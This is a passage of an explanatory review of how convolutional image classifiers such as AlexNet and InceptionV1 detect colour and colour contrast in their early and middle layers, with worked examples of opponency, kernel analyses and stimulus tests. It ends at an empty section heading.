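# Colour sensitivity and colour-contrast detection in the early and middle layers of image classifiers

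## Colour images, convolutional units and four meanings of colour sensitivity

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "lemon" or "tennis ball". Many classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which are stacks of layers that each hold many small pattern detectors. Training on labelled photographs determines the detectors' settings. Some detectors respond to colour, or to one colour next to another. Researchers study them to learn how the networks work and to compare them with cells in the visual systems of monkeys and humans.

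Researchers use the term "colour-sensitive" in different senses, and their published counts of colour-sensitive detectors disagree. Flachot's doctoral thesis, *On the Color Vision of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), reviews two of these counts. In 2017, Engilberge and colleagues found that fewer than 15 per cent of the detectors in each layer of two networks were colour-sensitive. In 2018, Rafegas and colleagues found an average of 32 per cent in another network. Flachot attributes the difference mainly to the photographs each group used. The groups also used different measurements. Engilberge's group tested hue with single-hue images, while Rafegas's group examined the image patches that excited each detector most.

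### From pixels to units

A digital colour image stores the intensities of red, green and blue light at each pixel as three numbers, usually from 0 to 255. An image 224 pixels on a side, a common input size for these networks, is therefore a block of 224 × 224 × 3 numbers.

A unit is one output channel of a layer. It multiplies the numbers in a small window by a set of weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a rectifier, which keeps positive values and sets negative values to zero:

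response = max(0, b + Σ w·x)

Here x stands for the numbers in the window, w for the weights and b for the constant. The array of weights is the unit's filter, or kernel, and the unit applies the same filter at every position of the image. In the first layer of the network InceptionV1, the window is 7 × 7 pixels, so a filter has 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 weights. If the weights on the red channel are positive and those on the green channel negative, red light raises the sum and green light lowers it. Training determines which units respond to colour, without anyone assigning them in advance.

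Each layer after the first takes the previous layer's outputs as its input. The region of the image that can affect a unit at a given position, called its receptive field, therefore grows with depth. A unit with a 3 × 3 filter on top of another 3 × 3 layer draws on 5 × 5 pixels, and a third such layer extends this to 7 × 7. Layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring values make the receptive field grow faster. Flachot gives about 5 pixels as a typical width for a first-layer receptive field in a 224-pixel image, and nearly the whole image for the last layers. A first-layer unit computes a weighted sum of pixels before its rectifier, whereas units in later layers work on values that earlier rectifiers have cut off at zero.

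Four networks recur in this literature. AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers, won the 2012 ImageNet competition to sort photographs into a thousand categories, and made convolutional networks popular. The VGG networks stack small 3 × 3 filters in a plain sequence, with 13 convolutional layers in VGG-16 and 16 in VGG-19. InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, runs filters of several sizes side by side within a block and joins their outputs. ResNet adds each block's input back to its output, which makes much deeper networks trainable. All four date from 2012 to 2015 and are far behind current systems, but researchers use them as test cases because their weights are public and there is a decade of measurements for comparison. In AlexNet, VGG and ResNet, "early" and "middle" layers mean roughly the first and second thirds of the convolutional layers. In InceptionV1, the early layers are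 only the three opening convolutions, conv2d0 to conv2d2, and the middle layers are only mixed3a and mixed3b, the first two of its nine blocks, which lie well before the network's halfway point.

### Describing a colour

Red, green and blue intensities suit a screen but are awkward for describing how two colours differ. Hue is the attribute by which a colour is red, yellow, green or blue. Luminance is the intensity of light weighted by the eye's sensitivity, whatever the hue. Chroma and saturation both describe how strong a colour is, and many writers use the terms interchangeably. CIE's *chroma* (2020), an entry in the vocabulary of the International Commission on Illumination, defines chroma as colourfulness judged against the brightness of a similarly lit grey or white area. In other words, chroma is a colour's distance from a grey of the same lightness. CIE's *saturation* (2020), in the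 same vocabulary, defines saturation as colourfulness judged against the coloured area's own brightness.

The HSV colour space (hue, saturation, value) gives a quick approximation of these attributes. A pixel with red 200, green 100 and blue 50 is a brownish orange. On a scale from 0 to 1, these values are 0.78, 0.39 and 0.20.

- Value is the largest of them, 0.78.
- Saturation is the gap between largest and smallest, 0.59, divided by the value: 0.75.
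- Hue is an angle on a circle with red at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°. Red is the largest number here, so the angle is 60° × (100 − 50) / (200 − 50) = 20°, a third of the way from red to yellow.

Halving all three numbers, to 100, 50 and 25, turns the pixel dark brown. Its hue is still 20° and its saturation still 0.75, but the gap between the largest and smallest numbers, a rough measure of chroma, has dropped from 0.59 to 0.29 on a scale of 0 to 1. A nearly black pixel with red 10, green 0 and blue 0 has the maximum saturation of 1. An experimenter who reports that a unit responds most strongly to "saturated colours" may therefore have varied something quite different from chroma. Value can't stand in for luminance either, because pure yellow and pure blue both have a value of 1, although yellow is far more luminous.

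Colour contrast is a difference in hue or chroma between neighbouring parts of an image. A red area next to a green area of the same luminance has colour contrast, but the border between them would disappear in a black-and-white photograph that preserved luminance.

### Single and double opponency

The vocabulary for units that compare colours comes from the physiology of vision, where a cell is opponent if some stimuli excite it and others of the same kind inhibit it. Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020), in *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, applied this definition to networks by using a unit's response to a black image as the baseline. A unit is colour-opponent if some hues raise its response above the baseline and others lower it below. Because a rectifier sets negative values to zero, they used the sum before the rectifier to find the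 most inhibitory colour. They also expect the colour pairs in networks to follow the extremes of the red, green and blue channels, because a network receives channel values rather than cone signals.

A single-opponent unit has the same colour preference across its whole receptive field, while a double-opponent unit's preference reverses from one part of the field to another. Oxford University Press' *Essay 5.1 More About Opponent Processing in Color Vision* illustrates the difference with round receptive fields laid across a red–green border. The single-opponent cell, with red excitation in the centre and green inhibition in the surround, responds best when its receptive field is entirely on the red side. The double-opponent cell is neutral on either plain side and responds best at the border, with its centre on red and part of its surround on green.

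Two halves, left and right, make the arithmetic easier to follow than a centre and a surround:

- Single-opponent: [red +, green −] on the left, [red +, green −] on the right.
- Double-opponent: [red +, green −] on the left, [red −, green +] on the right.
- Light–dark edge, for comparison: [red +, green +] on the left, [red −, green −] on the right.

Let every weight be +1 or −1. Full red or full green counts as 1, mid-grey as 0.5 in both channels, and black as 0.

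| Left half, right half | Single-opponent | Double-opponent | Light–dark edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| red, red | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| green, green | 0 (sum −2) | 0 | 0 |
| red, green | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| green, red | 0 | 0 (sum −2) | 0 |
| grey, black | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| red, black | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Red beside black excites all three units equally, so a strong response to it does not show which kind of unit is responding. Uniform colours do not reveal the double-opponent unit at all, because the contributions of its two halves cancel. De, Horwitz and Pasternak (2022), in *Coding of chromatic spatial contrast by macaque V1 neurons*, describe the same cancellation for a cell in the monkey's primary visual cortex (V1): if the cell weights its two halves equally, light that excites one half cancels its own effect when it also falls on the other. *Reconciling Color Vision Models With Midget Ganglion Cell Receptive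 Fields* explains that this arrangement is useful because the colour of the illumination changes slowly across a scene while surface colours change abruptly at object boundaries, so a double-opponent field responds to the boundaries and only weakly to a change of lighting.

This cancellation can cause automatic tests to misclassify units. Harris and colleagues tested colour opponency with uniform hues and spatial opponency with grey gratings (striped patterns), and counted a unit as double-opponent if it passed both tests. The double-opponent unit in the table is a perfect colour-edge unit, but it would fail both, because plain colours cancel between its halves and grey cancels between its channels. Flachot similarly objects that neither kind of stimulus contains colour contrast. Trained units seldom balance exactly, and Harris and colleagues applied no tolerance around the baseline, so a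 small imbalance is enough for a unit to pass, even if its opponency is slight.

### Four claims about a unit

A unit can be sensitive to colour in four senses. Its response may change when colour is removed (colour dependence), it may respond most strongly to a particular hue (hue preference), its response may rise as colours move away from grey (growth with chroma), or it may respond to a difference in colour between parts of the image (colour-contrast response). A unit can have one of these properties and lack another.

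Colour dependence is the weakest claim. An experimenter tests for it by showing the same image in colour and in grey and comparing the responses. A unit can depend on colour without preferring any hue. Suppose six first-layer units compute the rectified differences red − green, green − red, green − blue, blue − green, red − blue and blue − red, and a second-layer unit adds them. The total is always twice the gap between the largest and smallest channel, so it is 2 for every pure hue and 0 for every grey. *The physiology and psychophysics of the color-form relationship*, a review, similarly notes that a "color cell" in one study of V1 was a cell that responded more to pure-colour gratings than to luminance gratings, and need not have preferred any particular colour.

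The comparison also depends on how the image is converted to grey. A common formula sets grey to 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue, which turns a pure blue pixel (0, 0, 255) into (29, 29, 29). A unit that simply adds the three channels gets 255 from the blue pixel and 87 from the grey one, so it would look colour-dependent even though it measures only an amount of light.

Demonstrating a hue preference requires a peak in the responses to a series of hues, ideally with chroma and luminance held constant. In the first layer, the weights can show the preference directly. For example, a yellow-field unit has weights of +1 on red, +1 on green and −2 on blue at every position. It responds most to uniform yellow, and its response is zero both to grey and to a border with yellow on one half and blue on the other. The unit therefore has a clear hue preference but no preference for edges.

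A unit can prefer one hue without being opponent. Harris and colleagues describe a unit in a small trained network whose response peaked at a hue of about 240° (blue) but stayed above the baseline for every hue they showed. An image of its receptive field, computed from gradients, looked like a red-and-blue centre and surround, but the measured responses did not support this. They raise a related objection to Rafegas and Vanrell (2018), who called a unit double-opponent if the patches that excited it most fell into two roughly opposite hues. Excitation by two colours does not show that anything inhibits the unit, which may respond to both without distinguishing them.

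Testing whether a unit's response grows with chroma requires a series of colours running from grey outwards at one hue. *Spatial and Colour Opponency in Anatomically Constrained Deep Networks* (Harris, Mihai and Hare, 2019) used only fully saturated patches, which are suitable for comparing hues but don't show the effect of chroma. Because a first-layer unit computes a weighted sum, its response, once above zero, rises steadily as a colour moves from grey towards the preferred hue. The response of a unit in a higher layer may not keep rising. For example, let x be the excess of red over green, and suppose a later unit computes max(0, x) − 2 × max(0, x − 0.4). Its response climbs to 0.4 at x = 0.4, then falls to zero at x = 0.8, so it responds more strongly to a muted red than to a vivid one. Raising saturation in HSV while holding value fixed is a poor way to run the test, because it lowers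 the weaker channels and so also darkens the colour.

The effect of colour contrast also depends on spatial pattern. In *Cortical double-opponent cells and human color perception*, Shapley, Nunez and Gordon (2019) asked nine people to rate how saturated a fine red-and-grey checkerboard and a plain red square looked. As colour contrast rose, the ratings climbed much more steeply for the checkerboard. They hypothesise that double-opponent cells drive the perception of the checkerboard and that these cells' responses grow more with contrast than those of single-opponent cells, which single-cell recordings could test. Similarly, a network unit may show no growth in response to a chroma series on plain patches, even if it would respond strongly to the same colours in a pattern.

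The label "colour contrast", given to a family of InceptionV1 units, implies a colour-contrast response, which takes the most controls to establish. The stimulus has to place two colours side by side. *Spatial Structure of Cone Inputs to Color Cells* (Conway, 2001) did this with adjacent red and green spots in the receptive fields of monkey cells. The response to the border should exceed the response to either colour filling the whole field, which rules out a field unit like the yellow one. It should also exceed the response to a grey border with the same luminance step, because otherwise the unit may be an ordinary edge detector. A double-opponent unit passes both comparisons but shows no hue preference on plain patches.

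Above the first layer, the responses to the two halves of a plain colour may not cancel. If separate units rectify the left and right halves before a later unit adds them, the later unit's response to the red–green border is still 2, but its response to uniform red or uniform green is now 1. De and colleagues draw the same distinction for cells in V1, where a nonlinear combination of the two halves encodes surfaces as well as edges. A unit that responds to a plain colour may therefore still detect colour contrast, and the evidence is how much more strongly it responds to the border.

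## What the filters and connection weights show

A researcher can look for colour units in a trained network by examining its weights, without showing it any images. This works best in the first layer, where each weight multiplies the red, green or blue value of a pixel. In later layers, each weight multiplies another unit's response, so its meaning depends on what that unit detects.

### Contrast in the first layer

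Before its rectifier, a first-layer unit computes

r = w·x + b

where w·x is the sum of all the products of weights and channel values. Suppose the unit's window contains a uniform grey of level m, with a pattern p laid over it at contrast c. Each channel of each pixel then has the value x = m + c·p, and

r = m·Σw + c·(w·p) + b

If the weights sum to zero, the first term is zero and the grey level doesn't affect the response. The pattern's contribution, c·(w·p), is proportional to the contrast, and if b is also zero, so is the whole response. If the weights don't sum to zero, the grey background adds a fixed amount, and the response still changes linearly with contrast.

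The pattern can be grey or coloured. The double-opponent filter and the light–dark edge filter from the earlier example both have weights that sum to zero. If each filter sees its preferred border on a mid-grey background, with every channel departing from 0.5 by 0.5 × c, the two give identical results:

| Contrast c | Double-opponent filter, red–green border | Light–dark filter, light–dark border | Either filter with b = −0.5, after the rectifier |
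|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |

A first-layer unit therefore responds strongly to high contrast by construction, so this is not evidence that training favoured vivid colours. A negative constant adds a threshold, as in the last column, where doubling the contrast from 0.5 to 1 triples the response. The constant cannot make the response to the preferred pattern fall as contrast rises.

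The same arithmetic determines which image excites a first-layer unit most. Channel values run from 0 to 1, so the sum is largest when every channel with a positive weight is at 1 and every channel with a negative weight is at 0. Each pixel of the best image is therefore black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan or magenta. If the weights at one pixel are +0.10 on red, +0.09 on green and −0.01 on blue, the filter responds almost equally to red and green and very little to blue, but the best colour for that pixel is still pure yellow, because each channel goes to the limit of its range however small its weight.

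Whether responses in later layers keep growing with contrast has to be measured. In a plain stack of convolutions and rectifiers, doubling the contrast would double the responses if every constant in the network were zero and grey produced no first-layer response. Rectifiers preserve this scaling because max(0, c·s) equals c·max(0, s) for any positive c. Trained networks have non-zero constants, which can make a later unit's response level off or decline as contrast increases. InceptionV1 also uses local response normalisation, which scales down a unit's response when other units at the same position respond strongly. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) reported that small errors in this step in the Lucent software library's copy of the network significantly changed the model's behaviour.

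### Colour and luminance kernels in AlexNet

The weights can show how many first-layer units compare colours and which colours they compare. Flachot and Gegenfurtner (2018) measured this in AlexNet in *Processing of chromatic information in a deep convolutional neural network*. They trained 34 instances of the network on ImageNet and added one pretrained instance. The instances differed slightly because training includes random steps. Each has 96 first-layer kernels, for a total of 3,360.

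They described the kernels in a colour space whose axes are the principal components of the training pixels. These are the directions along which the pixel values vary most, chosen so that values along different directions are uncorrelated. In photographs the red, green and blue channels mostly rise and fall together, so one axis runs roughly from dark to light and the other two carry colour. Two angles give a kernel's preferred direction in this space. The azimuth gives the hue. The elevation is 0° for a kernel that responds only to colour, 90° for one that responds only to light and dark, and 45° for one that responds equally to both.

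A simplified version, in which the light–dark direction consists of equal parts of red, green and blue, shows how the elevation works:

sin(elevation) = |R + G + B| / (√3 × √(R² + G² + B²))

Here R, G and B are a kernel's weights on the three channels at one pixel.

| Weights (R, G, B) | Elevation | Side of the 45° cut |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 0) | 0° | colour |
| (1, 0, 0) | 35° | colour |
| (1, 0.5, 0) | 51° | luminance |
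| (1, 1, 1) | 90° | luminance |

Flachot and Gegenfurtner called kernels with angles up to 45° "color" kernels and the rest "luminance" kernels. A "color" kernel need not be colour-opponent. For example, the kernel in the second row of the table counts as a "color" kernel, but it takes input only from the red channel and is not inhibited by green or blue.

Flachot reports that the kernels fell into two clusters of about equal size, one responding mostly to colour and the other mostly to light and dark. The cut at 45° runs between the clusters, so moving it a few degrees should change the count only slightly. About half of the kernels in AlexNet's first layer are therefore colour kernels, far more than the under 15 per cent in Engilberge and colleagues' count.

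An automatic labelling by MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, gives an even lower count. It scores each unit by how well the area where the unit is active overlaps with areas that people have labelled, such as "red" or "sky". Only 13 of the 96 first-layer units reached the threshold, and six of those matched a colour: three red, one yellow, one purple and one blue. This score is a poor guide to colour contrast because a unit that responds along the border between two colours would overlap poorly with a labelled area of either colour.

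The preferred hues of kernels in the colour cluster were concentrated along two axes of the colour space, 0°–180° and 90°–270°. These axes match the two colour components of the training pixels. The components are uncorrelated with each other, so kernels aligned with them avoid encoding the same information twice. Flachot and Gegenfurtner compared this with colour-responsive cells in the primate thalamus, a relay between the eye and the cortex, which also favour two colour directions.

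The resemblance is loose, because the distribution of hues was broad and the two axes became visible only when Flachot pooled all 35 instances. Training seems to make kernels near the two axes more common, but a single trained AlexNet still has first-layer kernels for a wide range of hues.

Flachot used altered photographs instead of weights and found a similar division into colour-responsive and colour-indifferent kernels at the start of VGG-16 and VGG-19. The proportions may still vary among networks, so a share measured in AlexNet is a weak basis for predicting the share in another network. *CNN Filter DB* (Gavrikov, 2022), a survey of filters from many trained models, found that the filters of different classifiers differ in the first layers as well as in the deep ones, contrary to the prevailing opinion. Many publicly available models also contained degenerate layers, whose filters look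 random, hardly vary or consist largely of zeros.

### Separate streams for colour and luminance

AlexNet's designers split its early layers into two parallel streams so that two graphics processors could train it together. Each stream has 48 of the 96 first-layer kernels, and the streams exchange no information until after the second layer. Training did not specify what either stream should do, but the designers noticed that one had learned black-and-white Gabor filters, striped filters that detect edges and lines at a particular orientation, while the other had learned colour detectors that respond to coarse patterns.

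Flachot and Gegenfurtner found that the colour and luminance kernels were more separated than expected by chance in 32 of their 35 instances, and nearly perfectly separated in many.

The frequency of near-perfect splits is more informative than statistical significance alone, because even a modest imbalance can be significant. If a network had 48 colour kernels and they were assigned at random to two streams of 48 kernels each, each stream would get 24 on average, and a split of 30 to 18 would be rare enough to pass the usual 5 per cent test.

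Instances with cleaner separation classified images slightly more accurately (r = 0.41). Separation accounted for about 17 per cent of the variation in accuracy, which differed by less than half a percentage point across all 35 instances. Cleaner separation may not have caused the higher accuracy, since a training run that happened to go well could have produced both.

In *Branch Specialization*, Voss, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) reported that the same division recurs when AlexNet is retrained, when the first few layers of other architectures are split in two, and when the training photographs come from Places, a collection of scenes, instead of ImageNet. They suggest a feedback loop during training. If the first layer of a stream happens to contain a few colour filters, the second layer can build colour features from them, which make further colour filters in the first layer more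 useful. *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition* (2022) cites several other architectures and tasks in which researchers had seen parallel branches specialise.

Tamura (2023), in *Spontaneous segregation of visual information between parallel streams*, also observed colour and shape information separating in a two-stream AlexNet. Tamura (2025), in *Acquisition of similar properties by filters in the same stream*, divided the first layer into 32 streams of two filters each. The streams merge in pairs from layer to layer, and the last two merge after the fifth convolutional layer. Tamura trained 16 instances of the network and gave each filter a colour index based on how similarly its red, green and blue weights vary. The index is 0 for a grey filter and near 1 for a strongly coloured one.

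Tamura found that filters in the same stream had more similar colour indices than filters in distant streams, and the effect of distance was significant in all 16 instances of the network. In one instance, the first 16 streams held mostly orientation filters and the other 16 held mostly colour filters. These two groups of streams are the last to merge. Filters in the same stream also tended to prefer similar hues, but the effect of distance was significant in only eight instances, and some streams paired opposite hues, such as orange and cyan.

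Tamura also deleted one stream at a time. In one instance, the full network ranked the correct category in its top five for 44.9 per cent of images, and deleting a stream lowered this to between 35.3 and 43.9 per cent. Deleting a stream tended to reduce accuracy more when its two filters had similar colour indices (average r = −0.34 between the difference in index and the loss of accuracy), although the correlation was significant in only seven of the 16 instances. Whether the two filters preferred the same hue made no measurable difference. Networks with more similar colour indices within streams were not more accurate. Like the results for AlexNet, these findings give little support to the idea that separating colour from luminance improves recognition much.

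The separation may exist even in networks without streams. Voss and colleagues took the absolute values of the weights between the first two convolutional layers of an unbranched InceptionV1 stem, treating excitation and inhibition alike. They then applied singular value decomposition, which finds the strongest patterns in a table of numbers. The strongest pattern separated colour units from black-and-white ones, and the next seemed to track how fine the detail was, although the researchers put a question mark after both labels.

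The first pattern could separate colour units from the others only because their weights are larger or smaller overall. In a table with no negative numbers, the entries of the strongest pattern all share one sign, so the pattern partly reflects the size of each unit's weights. A second experiment supports the researchers' reading more directly. They trained a small network with four first-layer branches, which specialised in fine black-and-white patterns, medium patterns that were mostly black-and-white, medium colour patterns, and coarse colour patterns.

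### Colour families in InceptionV1

In 2020, Olah and colleagues sorted all 1,056 units in the first five layers of InceptionV1 into families by inspecting feature visualisations, dataset examples, and the weights that connect each unit to the layers before and after it. They considered some families real groupings and others just convenient, and they gave many units only a few minutes' attention. Because they worked by eye, a family name such as "color contrast" is an informed hypothesis about a unit, and units with that name may not have passed the border tests described earlier.

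According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, 85 per cent of the filters in conv2d0 detect either lines or contrasting colours. That is about 54 of the layer's 64 filters. Many of these filters are untidy compared with those of other networks. Olah and colleagues suspect that the training signal reached the early layers only weakly, because InceptionV1 predates batch normalisation, a technique that makes deep networks easier to train.

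The next layer, conv2d1, has 1 × 1 filters, so each unit has a single weight for each conv2d0 unit. Gabor filters in conv2d0 usually come in pairs with opposite signs, and a conv2d1 unit that adds both members of a pair responds to an edge whichever side is dark.

The same method works for colour. Suppose one filter gives 2 for red on the left and green on the right, and its opposite gives 2 for green on the left and red on the right. After the rectifier, each gives 0 for the other's pattern, so a unit that adds them gives 2 for either border and 0 for a plain colour. This unit detects the border but does not indicate which colour is on which side. Olah and colleagues found colour-contrast units of this kind in conv2d1.

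The 3 × 3 filters in conv2d2 combine responses from neighbouring positions, so units can detect new spatial arrangements. Colour centre-surround units appear in this layer and respond to one colour in the middle with a different one around it. A simple one would have positive weights to an orange detector at the central position and to a blue detector at the eight positions around it. Colour and texture detectors start to make up a large part of this layer, and line detectors make up about a quarter.

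Before mixed3a, the colour-contrast units mostly compare nearly complementary colours, such as blue and yellow. From mixed3a onwards, many colour units compare a colour with its absence. A first-layer filter can't do this alone because it computes a weighted sum, and if grey leaves that sum unchanged and blue raises it, yellow must lower it. If a filter's colour signal is +1 for blue, 0 for grey and −1 for yellow, a linear unit that subtracts the signal on the right from the signal on the left gives 1 for blue beside grey and 2 for blue beside yellow. Once a rectifier has set the negative signals to 0, yellow counts the same as grey and both borders give 1, so the unit distinguishes blue from everything that isn't blue.

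This change affects which colours an experimenter should test. A unit that makes a linear blue–yellow comparison responds most strongly to a blue–yellow border, while a unit that detects blue against its absence responds no more strongly to that border than to blue beside grey. Testing both borders distinguishes the two kinds of unit. Colour centre-surround units also appear in mixed3b, alongside curve detectors and object-boundary detectors.

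### The black-and-white detector

Some of the mixed3a units that compare colour with its absence respond when colour is missing. Olah and colleagues examined one of these, a black-and-white detector, and found that nearly all of its large weights are negative and connect it to colour units in the previous layer. They summarise its computation as NOT (colour 1 OR colour 2 OR ...).

Inputs that have passed through a rectifier are never below zero, so negative weights can only reduce the response. Something else has to supply it, either a positive constant or positive weights to other units. Take a constant of 1 and give the detector weights of −1 to the six colour-difference units from the earlier example, whose responses add up to twice the gap g between the largest and smallest channel. The detector's response is then

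r = max(0, 1 − 2g)

| Colour | Gap g | Response |
|---|---|---|
| black, white or any grey | 0 | 1 |
| dark brown (100, 50, 25) | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| brownish orange (200, 100, 50) | 0.59 | 0 |
| pure red | 1 | 0 |

The result is a graded version of the logical formula, in which several weakly active colour units can together switch off the detector. The detector is colour-sensitive, but it responds most to grey rather than to vivid colours. Olah and colleagues suggest that such units may help the network recognise greyscale pictures, which could be more common in some ImageNet categories than in others.

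Voss and colleagues found that all nine black-and-white-versus-colour units lie in the branch with 5 × 5 filters, one of several parallel branches in mixed3a. This branch contains 32 of the block's 256 units. If the nine units were scattered at random across the block, the probability that all of them would fall in this branch would be less than one in a hundred million.

Filter size alone doesn't explain the concentration. The 5 × 5 branch of the next block, mixed3b, contains all 30 of that layer's curve-related units but shows no comparable specialisation in colour. The probability holds only if each unit's placement is independent of the others', which is doubtful because units in the same branch share inputs.

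Those shared inputs also complicate the reading of the weights. Before the 5 × 5 filters, the branch has a 1 × 1 layer that compresses the previous layer's output into fewer channels, followed by a rectifier. Olah and colleagues multiplied the two sets of weights together and displayed the product as though the rectifier were absent. Two different mechanisms could give the same negative product:

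- An intermediate unit responds to colour, and the detector subtracts its response. Stronger colour keeps pushing the detector's sum down.
- An intermediate unit responds to grey, colour switches it off, and the detector adds its response. Once the intermediate unit is off, stronger colour has no further effect.

The displayed weights correctly indicate that colour lowers the response, but only a chroma series could show how much colour is needed to lower it and whether the effect levels off.

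### Colour features spread across several units

Counting colour units assumes that each unit represents one feature. But some units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated patterns. A common explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units by encoding each one across a combination of units.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that researchers train to find such combinations. It rewrites the list of a layer's responses at one image position, x, as a sum:

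x ≈ b + f₁·d₁ + f₂·d₂ + ...

Each d is a fixed direction (a particular mixture of units), and each f measures how strongly the corresponding feature is present. Training favours solutions in which only a few f values are nonzero at any one position. Gorton trained autoencoders on the five layers that Olah and colleagues had sorted, with twice as many features as units in conv2d0, four times as many in conv2d1 and conv2d2, and eight times as many in the mixed layers.

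The clearest result for colour concerns unit 44 of conv2d1, which Olah and colleagues had been unable to assign to any family. Gorton's autoencoder broke it down into features for brightness gradients at various orientations, colour contrast, and complex Gabor patterns (edges regardless of exact position and polarity). Counting only the units in colour families therefore misses part of the layer's colour-contrast coding. It could also overstate that coding if units in those families contribute to features unrelated to colour.

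Gorton presents these results as examples and doesn't estimate how many colour features a layer contains. Her main experiments covered only part of the mixed layers. In mixed3a she used the branch with 3 × 3 filters, which excludes the nine black-and-white-versus-colour units, and in mixed3b she used the 5 × 5 branch, where curves predominate. She later trained an autoencoder on all the branches of mixed3b together and found that many features were spread across branches, so an autoencoder limited to one branch can miss features or capture only part of them.

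In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) applied a related method to the five blocks after mixed3b, from mixed4a to mixed4e. His autoencoders keep only the 32 strongest features at each position and set the rest to zero. He found that units in a mixed4d branch with 1 × 1 filters carry a large part of most colour features in that block. A 1 × 1 filter combines information at a single position, so it can't compare neighbouring positions itself, although its inputs may already contain comparisons made in earlier layers.

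Bozoukov argues that similar features tend to occur in branches of the same filter size from one layer to the next, and his main example is animal features in the 5 × 5 branches. Colour does not fit this pattern well, because it is concentrated in the 5 × 5 branch of mixed3a and the 1 × 1 branch of mixed4d. One result is based on hand-sorted units and the other on autoencoder features, so a direct comparison would require a common method, such as training an autoencoder on all the branches of mixed3a.

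## Responses to coloured discs, gratings and bars

Weights are hard to interpret after the first layer, so researchers also study units the way physiologists study nerve cells. They show them simple patterns, change one property at a time and record each response. Fu (2023) describes the usual laboratory procedure in *Mapping Visual Receptive Fields in Convolutional Neural Networks*. An electrophysiologist moves a spot of light or a bar around until a cell responds, then shows a wider range of patterns in that area to find which ones produce the strongest response. A graph of the response against one property, such as hue or orientation, is called a tuning curve.

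The method is easier to apply to a network than to nerve cells. An experimenter can calculate from the architecture which pixels can affect a unit, show the same pattern to every unit in a layer at once, and get the same response every time. The experimenter can also read the sum before the rectifier, which may be negative, unlike a nerve cell's firing rate. The method's weakness is the choice of patterns, because a unit that does not respond to any disc or bar in a test may still respond strongly to something more complicated.

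### Coloured discs in AlexNet

In *Processing of chromatic information in a deep convolutional neural network*, Flachot and Gegenfurtner showed AlexNet coloured discs on a grey background. Unlike a plain patch, a disc has a border and so contains some colour contrast, but the test does not separate responses to the border from responses to the surface. For example, the yellow-field unit from the earlier example would respond to the inside of a yellow disc, while a double-opponent unit would respond to the edge of a red one.

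A coloured disc on a grey background also provides only part of the contrast to which a double-opponent unit can respond. With the weights in the earlier red–green example, the unit's response is 1 for red beside mid-grey and 2 for red beside green.

Flachot's thesis reports that responses to coloured discs rose markedly relative to responses to greyscale patterns in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. It compares this rise with the increase in colour responses in V4 and VO, two areas of the primate visual cortex. However, units in that layer responded much more weakly to the discs overall than units in early layers. The 2018 paper also concludes that units in higher layers respond less to colour, on average, than units in earlier ones.

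Both statements can be true because one is about a ratio and the other is about an amount. Suppose a typical early unit has a response of 10 to a coloured disc and 10 to a grey one, while a typical late unit has responses of 2 and 1. The ratio of colour to grey has doubled from 1 to 2, although the response to colour has fallen by four-fifths. A ratio of two small responses is also sensitive to small changes. If the response to the grey disc rose by 1, the late unit's ratio would fall back to 1, but the early unit's would barely change.

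Flachot considers discs well suited to early layers but too simple for later ones. From the middle layers onwards, units respond to features that combine shape and colour, and a disc may contain nothing like the shape that most strongly activates a unit. The rise in the last layer is therefore weak evidence that late units respond preferentially to colour, and it has little bearing on the early and middle layers. Flachot and colleagues later replaced the discs with photographic patches chosen separately for each unit.

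### Sorting units with hues and gratings

Harris and colleagues applied the method to much smaller networks, which they trained themselves. They adapted a design by Lindsey and colleagues that imitates the path from the eye to the brain. Two convolutional layers represent the retina, and up to four more represent the ventral stream, the brain pathway involved in recognising objects. Harris and colleagues used 9 × 9 filters throughout and gave each convolutional layer 32 units, except for the second retinal layer, which had 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. This layer is a bottleneck that all information must pass through to reach the later layers.

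The main networks learned to classify the 32 × 32 pixel photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten categories. The group trained ten networks for each of 30 designs, which combined six bottleneck widths with five depths. Two 9 × 9 layers together cover 17 × 17 pixels, so a unit in the second layer draws on more than half the width of the image. An early unit in these networks therefore covers a much larger part of the image than an early unit in AlexNet.

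For the colour test, the group showed uniform patches at every whole degree of hue, with full saturation and a lightness of 0.5 in HSL, a colour space like HSV but with value replaced by lightness, the average of the largest and smallest channels. For the spatial test, they showed high-contrast grey gratings that varied in orientation, stripe width and phase (the position of the stripes). In each test, they classed a unit as opponent if some patterns raised its response above the baseline set by the black image and others lowered it below, non-opponent if patterns moved its response in only one direction, and unresponsive if no pattern excited or inhibited it. A unit could be colour-opponent, spatially opponent, both or neither.

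The classes depend on each unit's constant as well as its weights. Harris and colleagues note that an unresponsive unit's output may stay at zero for every pattern, which implies that they sorted units by their responses after the rectifier, where a unit that gives zero to black cannot fall below its baseline. With a constant of zero, the single-opponent unit from the earlier table gives 0 to black, 2 to red and 0 to green, and counts as non-opponent. With the same weights and a constant of 0.5, it gives 0.5, 2.5 and 0, and counts as opponent.

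In one control, the group found no opponent units in networks with random starting weights and concluded that training produces opponency. If the constants in those networks were zero, a common starting value, the test could not have detected any opponency. Another control used random weights with the same mean and variance as a trained network's filters. Some opponent units appeared, along with unresponsive ones, but they did not show the layer-by-layer pattern of the trained networks. Training therefore seems necessary for that pattern, even if the first control is inconclusive.

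In 2019, Harris and colleagues described the patches in the hue series as equiluminant because they all had the same HSL lightness, but HSL lightness is no better a measure of luminance than HSV value. By the grey formula given earlier, pure yellow has a luminance of 0.886 and pure blue 0.114. A unit that responded only to luminance would therefore have a tuning curve that peaked at yellow, and its apparent hue preference would be spurious. It would not be misclassified as colour-opponent, however, because none of the patches is darker than black.

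### The effect of a bottleneck

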